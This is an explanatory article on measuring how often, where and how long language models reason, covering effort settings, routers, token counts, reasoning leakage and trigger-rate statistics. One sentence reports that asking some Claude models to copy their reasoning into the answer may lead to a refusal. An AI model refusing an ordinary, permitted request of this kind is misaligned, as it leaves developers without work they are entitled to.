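# Measuring when language models use extended reasoning: frequency, placement, overthinking and underthinking

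## Extended reasoning and the three things to measure

Extended reasoning, which AI companies usually call thinking, is text that a language model generates to work on a problem before it answers or takes its next action. Language models generate text one token at a time, and a token is about the size of a short word or a piece of a longer one. A model that reasons first can restate the question, try an approach, check an intermediate result and abandon a path that fails, then build its answer on that work instead of having to solve the problem within the answer itself. According to *Thinking*, a page in Anthropic's developer documentation for its Claude models, this is why thinking helps most with mathematics, programming, analysis and long tasks that involve tools.

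The reasoning usually sits in a channel or between tags that separate it from the visible answer, and companies often hide it or show only a summary. Customers pay for it even when they can't read it. Anthropic charges the same price for thinking tokens as for output tokens, which is $40 per million for Claude Fable 5.2 according to its *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide*. OpenAI also bills for hidden reasoning, and tells developers to expect from a few hundred to tens of thousands of reasoning tokens, depending on the problem. At Anthropic's price, 500 thinking tokens cost two cents and 50,000 cost two dollars.

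Whether that money is well spent depends on the request. An easy request, from OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.1 for developers* (2025), is for the npm command that lists globally installed packages (npm is a tool for installing JavaScript software). A model can recall the one-line answer. In a hard request, from Anthropic's documentation, a user reports that a login test fails after an hour of uptime and asks the model to find and fix the cause. The model has to guess at causes, read the code and discard the guesses it rules out.

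A hybrid-reasoning model can answer either request in two modes, using the same weights (the numbers set during training). It reasons before answering in thinking mode and answers right away in direct mode, although some models then work through the problem in the visible answer. Claude Sonnet 5 is a hybrid model that thinks by default, but developers can turn thinking off.

### Who or what decides to reason

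The oldest way to control extended reasoning is a switch that a person sets for all requests. On Claude Opus 4.5, thinking stays off until the developer turns it on. OpenAI's equivalent is setting reasoning effort to `none`, which was the default for developers in GPT-5.1, released in November 2025. A switch works well when requests are similar, but for someone who receives both npm questions and login bugs, either setting will handle one of them badly.

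A numeric budget gives the person finer control. Older Claude models accept a thinking budget in tokens, and Anthropic's *Extended thinking* advises developers who set one to track the thinking tokens reported with each response, since the number used can differ from the budget. Anthropic has been retiring this control, and its newer models return an error if given a budget. The remaining numeric control is a hard cap on total output, which counts thinking and the answer together.

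Effort settings have largely taken the budget's place. The developer picks a level, and the level shifts how readily and how deeply the model reasons. Anthropic's *Steering thinking* describes five levels:

| Effort level | How Claude uses thinking |
|---|---|
| low | Keeps thinking to a minimum and skips it on simple tasks |
| medium | Thinks a moderate amount and may skip simple queries |
| high | Thinks on most requests that would benefit, and deeply on complex ones |
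| xhigh | Thinks more readily and further than at high, for long exploratory work |
| max | Thinks most readily and most deeply, with no limit on length |

Most Claude models default to high effort, while Opus 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 default to medium. OpenAI's scale runs from `none` and `minimal` up to `max`. The same level name can produce different behaviour in two models, even from one company. Anthropic's *Effort* warns that the same level produces different amounts of thinking on Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Sonnet 5. Lower effort also leads Claude to make fewer tool calls and write terser confirmations, so an evaluator who compares low with high effort cannot attribute the whole difference to thinking.

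A router reads each request and decides, in place of the user, whether to send it to a faster or a more deliberate model. OpenAI launched GPT-5 in ChatGPT with a router in August 2025. William Falcon, who runs the AI platform Lightning AI, told Fortune (2025) that the idea dates from around 2018 and that outsiders cannot know whether GPT-4 already had one. Routing makes measurement from outside difficult because a routed product looks like a single model.

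In the last arrangement, adaptive thinking, the model decides on each request whether to reason and for how long. Claude models now work this way by default, and the effort level guides these decisions. A simple factual question may get an immediate reply, while a difficult bug in the same conversation leads to long reasoning.

OpenAI's GPT-5.1 combined a router with adaptive thinking. *GPT‑5.1* (OpenAI, 2025) describes an Instant model that could decide when to reason before responding, a Thinking model that always reasoned but for varying lengths of time, and a router called Auto that chose between them. In *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum*, Simon Willison wrote that he had been unsure whether adaptive thinking was meant to replace the router until OpenAI's document made clear that the two would coexist. If a hard question is answered without reasoning, the router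 may have sent it to Instant by mistake, or Instant may have been the right choice but failed to reason. The distinction matters for measurement because the two errors need different fixes.

OpenAI has since moved much of the choice in ChatGPT back to the user. Storyboard18 reported that in December 2025 it removed automatic switching for free users and subscribers to its low-priced Go plan, citing user control. The Decoder suspected it did so because most people do not want to wait minutes for an answer. With GPT-5.5, users could turn automatic switching between Instant and Thinking on or off. With GPT-6, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT*, users set a slider that runs from Instant to Extra High, and some plans have a separate Pro option. On the Plus and Pro plans, Instant no longer moves up to a higher level when a request is complex, and OpenAI notes that typing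 "think harder" does not change this.

For developers, the trend is the opposite. They cannot turn thinking off on Claude Opus 5.5 or Claude Fable 5.2, and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra rejects the setting `none`. Smaller models often still let developers turn it off. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* lists GPT-6.1 Terra and GPT-6 Luna among those that accept `none`. Anthropic describes adaptive thinking on its strongest models as "always on", meaning that the model always has the option to think. It can still answer without thinking, and Anthropic states that no effort level guarantees reasoning on every request.

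That statement is fairly new. An earlier version of Anthropic's *Steering thinking*, from the time of Claude Opus 4.8, said that Claude "always thinks" at xhigh and max. A developer who treated the old wording as a measurement and assumed a trigger rate (the share of requests on which the model reasons) of 100 per cent would now be wrong.

Adding a sentence that asks Claude to think hard or answer directly can also change how much it thinks on a single message, but not reliably. Asking for a direct answer does not consistently reduce thinking on Claude Haiku 5.5. In Anthropic's tests, this request did not stop Claude Fable 5.2 from thinking at medium effort or above, although Fable 5.1 usually complied.

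### Reasoning between tool calls

No model can fix the login bug in one reply. The task needs an agent, a model that acts through tools such as a file reader or a code editor, receives the result of each action and then chooses the next. Each step is a turn, and the whole sequence of steps on a task is a trajectory. Current models can reason before the first action and again between later ones, which both Anthropic and OpenAI call interleaved thinking. In Anthropic's example, the agent finds that the code for retrying a login never refreshes an expired login credential, and then edits the file responsible. If the agent reasons just before that edit, it can use evidence it did not have when the task began.

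According to Anthropic, Claude typically does most of its reasoning in the first request after new input from the user. It can skip thinking in later requests that only process tool results, even at max effort, and it tends to think less per request as a conversation grows longer. Claude Sonnet 5.5 has a setting, `between_tools`, that turns off reasoning before the first action. According to Anthropic's *Change the model, effort, and thinking settings*, the model then thinks only between tool calls.

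The measured frequency of reasoning also depends on what counts as a turn. Anthropic uses "assistant turn" for the entire loop of tool calls up to the finished response. If an agent thinks in only the first of twenty steps in that loop, it has reasoned in 100% of its turns but 5% of its steps.

### Frequency, placement and length

Those twenty steps show why a single number for "how much a model thinks" is a poor guide, since it combines three quantities. Frequency is how often the model reasons, measured by the trigger rate. Placement is which requests, or which turns of a longer task, the model reasons on. Length is how many thinking tokens the model uses when it reasons.

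Averages hide the difference. Let *f* be the trigger rate and *L* the mean number of thinking tokens on the requests where the model reasons. Then

average thinking tokens per request = *f* × *L*

A model that reasons often but briefly can have the same average as one that reasons rarely but at length. Averages of this kind also can't measure placement, because it isn't in the formula.

Take an invented workload of ten requests, eight as easy as the npm question and two as hard as the login bug, and three imaginary models:

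| | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger rate | 100% | 20% | 20% |
| Thinking tokens when it reasons | 400 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Easy requests with reasoning | 8 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 2 of 8 |
| Hard requests with reasoning | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 | 0 of 2 |
| Average thinking tokens per request | 400 | 400 | 400 |

All three use 4,000 thinking tokens, which cost 16 cents at Fable's price. A and B differ in frequency, placement and length, but an invoice would not show these differences. C matches B in frequency, length and total tokens, but it reasons on exactly the wrong requests. Telling B from C requires a record that links each stretch of reasoning to its request.

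The controls affect these quantities differently. A switch sets frequency to either 0% or 100%. An effort level changes frequency and length together, which makes it hard to tell which of them changed the results. Adaptive thinking is mainly meant to improve placement. OpenAI claimed that GPT-5.1 Thinking ran about twice as fast as its predecessor on the quickest tasks and twice as slow on the slowest, which is a claim about length and how it varies with the task.

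### Overthinking and underthinking

Overthinking is reasoning that uses extra computation without improving the result, or that makes the result worse. Underthinking is skipping reasoning, stopping too soon or giving up a promising line when more reasoning would have improved the result. Both definitions compare the model's result with the one it would have reached with less or more reasoning. A long stretch of thinking on the login bug may therefore be useful, while even a short one on the npm question may be too much.

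OpenAI ran the npm question on two models, both at medium effort. GPT-5 took about 250 tokens and ten seconds. GPT-5.1 took about 50 tokens and two seconds, even though its visible answer was longer. Both gave a usable command, so an accuracy test would score them equally despite the fivefold difference in tokens. OpenAI picked this example for a product launch, and one request cannot establish how often GPT-5 overthought.

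Underthinking is hard to measure because a wrong answer has many possible causes. Suppose models A and B both answer all eight easy requests correctly and each fixes one of the two hard bugs, so both score 90 per cent. Model A spent 3,200 of its 4,000 thinking tokens on the easy requests, and all of those were wasted if it could have answered in direct mode. It may also have failed on its remaining bug because 400 tokens were too few. Model B failed after 2,000 tokens, perhaps because the bug was beyond it or perhaps because it also stopped too early. The score doesn't distinguish these cases, so separating them requires running the same request again with more reasoning and with less. Model A also shows that one model can overthink and underthink within the same ten requests, and that cutting its thinking on every request could reduce the overthinking but make the underthinking worse.

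The same ambiguity arises in ordinary use. When Claude reaches its output cap mid-response, Anthropic offers developers two opposite remedies, raising the cap or lowering the effort. The right choice depends on whether the truncated requests needed the reasoning, which developers can't tell from the error alone.

### Who needs the measurements

Developers need these measurements whenever they change a model, a setting or a prompt. A program that doesn't specify effort runs at high effort on Claude Opus 5 and medium effort on Opus 5.5, so an upgrade can change how often the model reasons even if the configuration stays the same. Anthropic advises developers who steer thinking through prompts to run a representative sample of their traffic with and without the new wording, and to compare how often thinking triggers, token use, latency and answer quality.

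Evaluators need these measurements to make fair comparisons, because two models tested at "high" may have done very different amounts of work. The people who pay for tokens have the most direct interest but often know the least, since they are billed for reasoning they cannot read. In the worst case OpenAI describes, a model reaches its token limit while still reasoning, so the customer pays for the input and the reasoning but receives no visible answer. OpenAI recommends that developers new to these models set aside at least 25,000 tokens for reasoning and output until they know how much their requests use.

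## Recording whether a model reasoned

To measure the frequency, placement and length of reasoning, an evaluator needs to record whether the model reasoned on each request and how many tokens it used to do so. Providers return several signals that can help, but none works on every model. Most of them also don't detect reasoning that a model writes in its visible answer.

### Blocks and tags

The most direct signal is the separate block that holds the reasoning. Its form differs between models, and an empty block can mean opposite things:

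| Model and setting | If the model reasoned | If it did not |
|---|---|---|
| Claude, summaries shown | A thinking block containing a summary | No thinking block |
| Claude, summaries omitted | A thinking block with no text in it | No thinking block |
| Qwen3, an open-weight family from Alibaba | Text between a pair of "think" tags | An empty pair of tags |

For Claude, the evaluator has to check whether a reasoning block exists, and for Qwen3, whether the block contains any text. Anthropic omits the text by default from Claude Opus 4.7 onwards, so a script written for Qwen3 would report a trigger rate of zero on these models. A script written for Claude would report 100 per cent on Qwen3 even in direct mode, where the block is present but empty.

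Counting thinking blocks can also overstate reasoning, because some Claude models write short progress updates between tool calls that arrive as thinking blocks. Under Anthropic's `updates` display setting, only these progress updates contain text, so a developer can filter them out.

The thinking setting in a request does not reliably show whether the model reasoned, so evaluators also need to check the response. If a developer switches thinking on or off in the middle of a tool-use loop, Anthropic's system turns thinking off for that request without returning an error. Anthropic tells developers to check for thinking blocks to see whether thinking was active. A request can also hide reasoning that did take place. OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* asks anyone hosting gpt-oss, the company's open-weight model, to return the raw reasoning in a separate `reasoning`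 property unless the request excludes it. If that property is missing, an evaluator has to check that the request did not exclude it before concluding that the model did not reason.

### Token counts

When a provider hides the reasoning, the best evidence that a model reasoned is usually the count of reasoning tokens in the usage data returned with each response. Anthropic calls this field `thinking_tokens` and OpenAI calls it `reasoning_tokens`. Both include it in the output total. In Anthropic's example, 312 of a response's 348 output tokens were thinking, leaving about 36 for the answer. The 312 covers the full reasoning, not the summary the customer sees. If the response is streamed, the breakdown comes only in the final usage message, so a logger that stops reading early will miss it.

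The subtraction is approximate because output can include hidden tokens other than reasoning tokens. A reply in the OpenAI developer forum thread *How are reasoning tokens, cached tokens, input tokens, and output tokens counted* gives the example of 3,000 reasoning tokens and a 300-token answer. The customer pays for about 3,300 output tokens, possibly slightly more.

Reasoning-token counts are less reliable when another company hosts the model or translates between formats. In *Why are reasoning_tokens for openai/gpt-oss-120b-maas always returned as 0?*, a user of Google's cloud posted a response that contained reasoning text ("We need to answer reflectively") but reported a reasoning count of zero. A user of Groq, another host, described the same fault in *GPT-oss-120b Reasoning Tokens Not Counted in Responses API Usage Statistics*. These are individual complaints, and the hosts may since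 have fixed the problem, but they show that a reported zero can be a counting error.

Sometimes the usage data has no field for reasoning tokens. In *No access to reasoning_tokens via Gemini API's OpenAI compatible layer*, a developer posted usage data from a Gemini model with 15 prompt tokens, 18 completion tokens and a total of 175. The other 142 tokens are presumably reasoning, but an evaluator can find them only by subtraction. An evaluator who read only the completion count would have concluded that the model answered in 18 tokens without thinking.

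### Summaries and response times

Summaries are weaker evidence than token counts because they can be missing even when the model reasoned. In the OpenAI forum thread *O3 model in API often omits reasoning summary despite reasoning.summary*, a developer who had requested detailed summaries from o3 reported getting none in more than 90 per cent of cases. Another developer in the thread later reported that summaries from GPT-5.2 were sometimes empty.

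The length of a summary also doesn't show how long the reasoning was. Anthropic has a different model write the summaries and warns that the visible token count will not match the billed token count. Comparisons over time are especially risky. According to AWS's *Differences in thinking across model versions* (2026), Claude 3.7 Sonnet returned its full thinking, while the Claude 4 models return a summary. Measured by visible text, reasoning would have appeared to drop at that upgrade even if the models reasoned equally long. Each Claude thinking block also carries a signature, an encrypted copy of the full reasoning, and at least one analysis of Claude Code in early 2026 used the signature's length to estimate the length of the reasoning.

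Asking the model to copy its reasoning into the answer is a poor workaround because it changes the behaviour under study. Anthropic also warns that such a request may lead to a refusal on several recent Claude models.

Response time can be measured for any model, but it mostly reflects how many tokens the model generated, whether or not they were used for reasoning. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Hybrid Thinking*, timed small models on MATH500, a set of 500 competition mathematics problems. Their hybrid version of Llama 3.1 took about 130 seconds per problem in thinking mode and 12 in direct mode. The ordinary Llama 3.1, which has no thinking mode, averaged 70 seconds with a standard deviation of 62 across ten runs, so someone judging a slow run by time alone could have mistaken it for a reasoning model.

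The time until the first visible word is an even worse sign of whether a model reasoned. OpenAI suggests that developers who want a quick first word ask the model for a short preamble before it reasons further, so a response that starts quickly may still contain a lot of reasoning.

### Reasoning that leaks into the answer

All of these signals except response time detect reasoning only in its own channel. They therefore miss leakage, which is reasoning that appears in the visible answer although the model ran in direct mode. The thinking block is then empty or absent and the thinking count is zero, but the customer still waits and pays for the reasoning as part of the answer.

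Wang and colleagues tested for leakage by running Qwen3-8B, a hybrid model, in both modes and comparing it with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an older model with no thinking mode. Besides MATH500, they used AIME24, which contains problems from a harder mathematics competition, and GPQA, which contains graduate-level science questions. They measured output length and counted reflection words such as "wait", "hmm" and "alternatively", which models tend to write when they stop to check their work or change their approach.

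| | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Qwen3-8B, direct mode | Qwen3-8B, thinking mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500, average tokens | 703 | 958 | 4,384 |
| MATH500, reflection words | 0 | 646 | 83,703 |
| AIME24, average tokens | 1,729 | 4,062 | 11,395 |
| AIME24, reflection words | 0 | 184 | 12,184 |
| GPQA, average tokens | 775 | 1,365 | 7,451 |
| GPQA, reflection words | 0 | 616 | 66,152 |

Direct mode suppresses most of the reflection, but its outputs are longer than the older model's on all three benchmarks, and more than twice as long on AIME24. Some direct-mode outputs on HRBench, a benchmark covered later, are also long.

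The word counts are totals over all responses, which makes them look more dramatic than they are. *Path-Lock Expert* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by much the same group, reports averages per answer for the smaller Qwen3-4B. On MATH500, the model wrote an average of 0.12 reflection words in direct mode, or about one word for every eight answers, compared with 19.6 in thinking mode. On AIME24, the direct-mode average was 2.54. This leakage is rare on the easier problems and common on the harder ones, where reasoning is also most likely to help.

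Qwen3 and Qwen2.5 differ in much more than whether they have a thinking mode, so the table alone cannot show that hybrid training causes leakage. *Demystifying Hybrid Thinking* provides stronger evidence from a better-controlled experiment. Wang and colleagues trained two versions of one base model, one only on direct answers and the other on a mixture of direct answers and reasoning. On MATH500, the direct-only version averaged 430 tokens and used no reflection words. The hybrid version, in direct mode, averaged 2,971 tokens and used 64,622 reflection words in total. It also solved 77 per cent of the problems, compared with 53 per cent for the direct-only version.

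That gain in accuracy suggests that leaked reasoning helps the model answer correctly. The group's attempt to reduce leakage with more training data and a two-stage training schedule provides further evidence. On MMLU-STEM, a set of science and mathematics questions, the new recipe cut direct-mode answers from 2,014 to 957 tokens on average and reflection words from 24,653 to 4,017, but accuracy fell from 81 to 61 per cent. On MATH500, the recipe reduced leakage with no loss of accuracy. The two recipes also differ in other ways, so leakage may not explain the whole drop. Still, comparing the two modes of a leaky model will probably underestimate what reasoning contributes, because the model does some reasoning in direct mode too.

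### How far to trust reflection words

Counting reflection words is easy, but a word such as "wait" doesn't prove that a model reasoned, since it can also appear in an answer about bus timetables. Such false positives seem to be rare. On MMLU, a general-knowledge benchmark covering 57 subjects, Wang and colleagues counted only 13 reflection words from the ordinary Qwen model, 13 from Llama and 21 from Microsoft's Phi.

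The bigger problem with counting reflection words is that it can miss reasoning. On TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, a hybrid Llama averaged 1,257 tokens in direct mode, compared with 9 for the ordinary Llama, but its answers contained no reflection words. Answer length and reflection-word counts can even move in opposite directions. *Path-Lock Expert* includes two sets of AIME24 results for Qwen3-4B in direct mode. The model averaged 4,636 tokens and 2.54 reflection words per answer in one set, and 12,506 tokens and 0.17 reflection words in the other. An evaluator who relied on word counts would conclude that the second set contained less reasoning, although its answers were almost three times as long.

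To find out whether the words indicate real reasoning, Wang and colleagues had another model, GPT-OSS-20B, sort responses into three groups:

- no reasoning
- implicit reasoning, where the thinking block is empty but the visible answer contains reasoning or reflection
- explicit reasoning, where the reasoning is inside the thinking block

They applied this to three sizes of Qwen3 on the same three benchmarks. The judge found implicit reasoning in 92 to 100 per cent of the direct-mode outputs flagged for reflection words, and explicit reasoning in 94 to 100 per cent of thinking-mode outputs. The control, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, wrote no reflection words on any benchmark, and the judge consistently labelled its outputs "no reasoning".

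The same results appear in *Demystifying Hybrid Thinking*, so the two papers provide only one validation. They also differ on what the 92 to 100 per cent refers to, which is direct-mode outputs in general in the earlier paper and only the outputs flagged by the words in the later one. If the later description is right, the check is evidence that flagged outputs do contain leakage, but it does not estimate how much leakage the words miss. The control does not provide that estimate either, because it comes from a model that seldom reflects.

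The judge seems to have counted hesitation and self-correction as reasoning, but accepted worked steps as part of a normal answer. The control model's answers to MATH500 averaged 703 tokens, which is too long for a bare result and almost certainly includes worked steps. This distinction is defensible, but evaluators need to make it deliberately, since many prompts request worked steps. In the example that Wang and colleagues print, the prompt tells Qwen3-8B to "reason step by step". The model leaves its thinking block empty, sets out numbered steps in the answer, writes "Wait — this is not correct" and ends with the wrong result. The steps follow the instruction, so only the change of course is clearly leakage.

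A model's name is also not enough to tell whether it reasoned. Qwen3-4B-Instruct has no thinking mode, but in *Path-Lock Expert* it averaged 9,932 tokens on AIME24 and solved 63 per cent of the problems, against 23 per cent for the hybrid Qwen3-4B in direct mode. By the usual signals it never reasons, because all of its reasoning is in the answer.

### Leakage in larger models

The Qwen experiments involve small models and mostly mathematics. *Beyond Correctness* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), from a different group based largely at Tencent, covers a wider range with PatternEval, a benchmark of 2,415 prompts, each with an image. The tasks include recognising objects, reading text and charts, and answering science questions. The researchers ran 25 model configurations on every prompt in both direct and thinking modes, changing only the reasoning control, so the answers can be compared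 in pairs.

A judge model then checked each visible answer for four failures: leakage, needless repetition, contradiction, and "performative reasoning", which is analysis presented for show that does not support the conclusion. It ignored any reasoning returned in a separate channel. Leakage includes draft analysis, self-correction and explicit thinking markers, but not concise, polished explanations. This exclusion avoids the difficulty with worked steps.

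The researchers compared five candidate judges with human labels on 2,500 responses to prompts outside the benchmark. Leakage proved much easier to judge than contradiction or performative reasoning. One candidate, Tencent's Hy3, was right 98.7 per cent of the time when it reported leakage, and found 83 per cent of the cases that humans had marked. On contradictions, its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was only 57 per cent. The researchers chose ByteDance's Seed-2.0-Pro as the final judge, partly because it could see the images. Seed-2.0-Pro is also one of the models under test, so its own low leakage rate deserves some caution.

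All 25 configurations leaked more in direct mode than in thinking mode, but the amounts varied enormously:

| Model | Leakage, direct | Leakage, thinking | "Trigger", direct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K2.6 | 47.39% | 0.13% | 49.63% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 30.35% | 1.45% | 33.18% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 25.71% | 2.98% | 29.32% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 18.93% | 1.93% | 22.06% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 2.12% | 0.17% | 35.67% |
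| GPT-5.5 | 0.29% | 0.00% | 5.04% |

The last column, "Trigger", is the share of PatternEval answers with at least one of the four failures and is unrelated to the trigger rate. GPT-5 Nano and Claude Opus 4.6 have similar Trigger figures, but most of Claude's failures involve leakage, while GPT-5 Nano's are mainly performative reasoning. Only the leakage columns are relevant to whether a model reasoned in its answer.

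Wang and colleagues built the benchmark from prompts that had produced failures, especially in direct mode, and then looked for similar prompts, so these percentages don't estimate how often leakage happens in ordinary use. The differences between models are more informative than the percentages themselves. GPT-5.5 hardly leaks even on prompts selected to provoke it, which shows that leakage is not an unavoidable result of turning thinking off.

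Training can raise or lower the leakage rate. When the researchers trained Qwen3-VL-8B further with rewards for correct answers only, direct-mode leakage rose from 23 to 32 per cent. Adding a small penalty for the four failures brought it down to 17 per cent, with almost the same accuracy on PatternEval. A leakage figure for one version of a model may therefore not apply to the next.

### A recording rule

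An evaluator can handle most of these problems by logging six things for each request: the mode requested, whether the response included a thinking block, the number of thinking tokens and of visible tokens, whether the answer contains leakage, and whether the output hit its length limit.

A model counts as having reasoned if its thinking-token count is above zero, or if its output contains a reasoning block that is neither a progress update nor an empty pair of tags. The count should be left blank, not entered as zero, if the provider does not report it or reports zero alongside reasoning text. If neither the count nor the block is available, the yes/no record should be "unknown".

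Leakage should be recorded in its own column, because combining it with the yes/no record would hide whether the model followed the setting. Reflection words and unusual length can flag answers for checking, but a person or a tested judge model should decide whether those answers contain leakage, using a written definition that specifies how to treat worked steps. The judge should also check some unflagged answers to find leakage that the flags miss.

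Three invented responses illustrate the rule. A developer sends the login bug to a Claude model with adaptive thinking, a geometry problem to Qwen3-8B in direct mode, and the login bug again to an OpenAI model at high effort with a cap of 4,000 output tokens.

| | Claude, login bug | Qwen3-8B, geometry | OpenAI model, login bug |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requested mode | Adaptive | Direct | High effort |
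| Thinking block | Present, no text | Empty tags | Reasoning text hidden |
| Thinking tokens | 1,850 | 0 | 4,000 |
| Visible tokens | 420 | 1,300 | 0 |
| Leakage | No | Yes | No answer to check |
| Hit length limit | No | No | Yes |
| **Did it reason?** | **Yes** | **No, but it leaked** | **Yes, for at least 4,000 tokens** |

A script that looked for reasoning text would have recorded "no" for all three. The Claude response counts as reasoning because it contains a thinking block and the token count confirms that reasoning took place. Qwen3-8B left its thinking channel empty, as instructed, but its answer changes course twice before reaching a result, so an unknown share of the 1,300 visible tokens was reasoning. The OpenAI response reached its cap before the model wrote any answer, so its count of 4,000 reasoning tokens is a minimum. If the developer averages it in as a complete response,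 the model will appear to need less reasoning for this bug than it does.

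## Counting how often reasoning occurs, and on which requests

A few simple measures can summarise a log that records, for each of *N* requests, whether the model reasoned (*r* = 1 if it did, 0 if it did not) and how many thinking tokens it used (*t*). Σ means the sum over all requests.

| Measure | Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger rate, *f* | Σ*r* / *N* | Share of requests with reasoning |
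| Skip ratio | 1 − *f* | Share of requests without reasoning |
| Unconditional mean, *M* | Σ*t* / *N* | Average thinking tokens over all requests |
| Conditional mean, *L* | Σ*t* / Σ*r* | Average thinking tokens where the model reasoned |
| *p*th percentile | Value that *p* per cent of the counts do not exceed | Typical and extreme lengths |

The evaluator should exclude requests with an "unknown" record from these sums but report how many there were. If 20 of 100 records are unknown and the model reasoned on 40 of the other 80 requests, the trigger rate is 50 per cent among the known requests and between 40 and 60 per cent overall.

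Papers use different names for the share of responses that contain reasoning. *AdaCoT* (Lou, Sun and colleagues, 2025, ByteDance) calls it the triggering rate, and *Ada-RS* (Ge, Li and colleagues, 2026, PayPal) calls it the thinking rate. Both count a response as reasoning if its thinking block contains text, so neither counts leakage, which is reasoning that appears outside the block.

### Why the two means can disagree

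Take an invented log of ten requests to a coding assistant. A developer runs them on an old model and again on its replacement, and records the thinking tokens:

| Request | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| List global npm packages | 100 | 0 |
| Rename a variable | 0 | 0 |
| Translate a button label | 0 | 0 |
| Convert a date format | 150 | 0 |
| Summarise a changelog | 200 | 0 |
| Explain an error message | 250 | 0 |
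| Write a regular expression | 300 | 0 |
| Speed up a database query | 1,000 | 900 |
| Fix the login bug | 2,500 | 2,200 |
| Find the cause of duplicate payments | 3,500 | 2,900 |
| **Trigger rate** | **80%** | **30%** |
| **Unconditional mean** | **800** | **600** |
| **Conditional mean** | **1,000** | **2,000** |
| **Median over all requests** | **225** | **0** |

The unconditional mean fell by a quarter while the conditional mean doubled, even though the new model did not use more tokens on any of the ten requests. The conditional mean rose because the model stopped reasoning on five easy requests, which removed their small counts and left only the hard requests in the average. A developer who saw only the conditional mean would wrongly conclude that the new model reasons at greater length.

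To find out whether reasoning length changed, the developer should compare the requests on which both models reasoned. On those three, the average fell 14 per cent, from 2,333 tokens to 2,000. The unconditional mean can also rise while the conditional mean falls. This happens when a model starts to think briefly about easy requests, even if nothing changes on the hard ones.

The median reasoning length over all requests is zero for any model that reasons on fewer than half of them, so a report should state whether its percentiles include requests without reasoning. Percentiles are less affected than means by responses that hit the length limit. A truncated response lowers the mean by an unknown amount, but it leaves the median unchanged if its recorded reasoning length is already above the median.

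### Percentiles of length and percentiles of difficulty

OpenAI used percentiles to compare GPT-5.1 Thinking with GPT-5 Thinking at launch. Its chart covered what OpenAI called "a representative distribution of ChatGPT tasks", with thinking time set to Standard for both models. Kellogg (2025) published a written description of the chart, which gives these changes in the number of tokens generated per response:

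| Percentile | GPT-5.1 compared with GPT-5 |
|---|---|
| 10th | −57% |
| 30th | −31% |
| 50th | 0% |
| 70th | +21% |
| 90th | +71% |

These figures roughly match the twofold changes in speed that OpenAI claimed at the two extremes. A 57 per cent cut means GPT-5 used 2.3 times as many tokens as GPT-5.1, and a 71 per cent increase means GPT-5.1 used 1.7 times as many as GPT-5.

In its text, OpenAI ranks tasks from fastest to slowest, which reflects the model's behaviour, but Kellogg calls these percentiles of "task difficulty", and the chart's title also refers to easy and hard tasks. Length percentiles come from sorting responses from shortest to longest. If an evaluator sorts each model's responses separately, the 10th percentile can be a different task for each model, and neither task has to be easy.

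Five invented tasks show how much this matters. Both new models below match OpenAI's percentages exactly:

| Task | Old model | New model X | New model Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easiest | 100 | 43 | 855 |
| Fairly easy | 200 | 138 | 484 |
| Medium | 300 | 300 | 300 |
| Fairly hard | 400 | 484 | 138 |
| Hardest | 500 | 855 | 43 |

A percentile chart would be identical for Model X, which moved its tokens to the hard tasks, and Model Y, which moved them to the easy ones. GPT-5.1 is probably much closer to Model X, since OpenAI's npm example shows a large cut in tokens on an easy request. Confirming this would require a measure of difficulty that does not depend on how long the models took.

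The example also shows why the bill can rise while the median stays the same. Both new models use 21 per cent more tokens in total than the old one, because the long responses account for most of the tokens.

### Breaking the counts down

A useful measure of difficulty has to come from outside the responses being counted. One option is a human label, such as the levels from 1 to 5 in MATH500. Another is a reference model's success rate on each problem, which *When2Think* (Shim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) used to train a small model to choose between modes. A success rate reflects what is hard for a model, which may differ from what is hard for a person. The success rate should come from separate runs, because otherwise a lucky or unlucky run could affect both the measured difficulty and the result.

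With either measure, the evaluator can draw a difficulty curve, which plots the trigger rate against difficulty. Each point needs an uncertainty interval and the number of requests it is based on. A flat line means the model reasons equally often on easy and hard requests, while a rising line means it reasons more often on harder ones. Models B and C from the earlier example have the same overall trigger rate, but B's curve rises from 0 on easy requests to 100 per cent on hard ones, while C's falls from 25 per cent to 0.

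On MATH500, the trigger-rate curve for the model Shim and colleagues trained rises from about 20 per cent at level 1 to over 70 per cent at level 5. On AIME24 and AIME25, the model reasoned every time. A trigger rate of 100 per cent can't show any further adaptation, so a second plot should show the conditional mean at each level.

Xu, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Stable Adaptive Thinking via Advantage Shaping and Length-Aware Gradient Regulation*, found a similar pattern. They trained two Qwen2.5 models to begin each response with a marker that selects thinking or direct mode. The training started with about 600,000 examples of each mode, followed by reinforcement learning with a small bonus for correct direct answers. The resulting skip ratios were:

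| Model size | MATH500 | AIME24 | AIME25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | 69.8% | 3.7% | 5.4% |
| 7 billion parameters | 77.6% | 12.5% | 9.6% |

Both models reasoned far more often on the AIME problems. The larger model skipped reasoning more often on all three benchmarks. This could be because more of the problems were easy for it, but training may also have given the two models different tendencies to reason.

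These ratios count empty thinking blocks, but some of the direct answers still contain reasoning, which is called leakage. In one AIME example from Xu and colleagues, the model leaves the block empty and then writes 2,977 tokens of visible working, in which it considers one representation of the problem and switches to another. The thinking version took 22,383 tokens on the same problem, so direct mode still used far fewer tokens.

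Counts by domain can reveal differences that an overall figure hides. In *HRBench*, Ning, Liu and colleagues (2026) had Qwen3.5-9B judge the difficulty of each problem and then sent it to a suitable mode. This router sent about 60 per cent of MATH500 to direct mode. Compared with thinking on every problem, it cut output tokens by 17 per cent in mathematics, 30 per cent in science and 5 per cent in code. The mathematics figure is an average of a 32 per cent cut on MATH500 and a 3 per cent cut on AIME25, so a breakdown by domain can still hide a difference in difficulty. Where there are enough requests, it is better to split the counts by both domain and difficulty.

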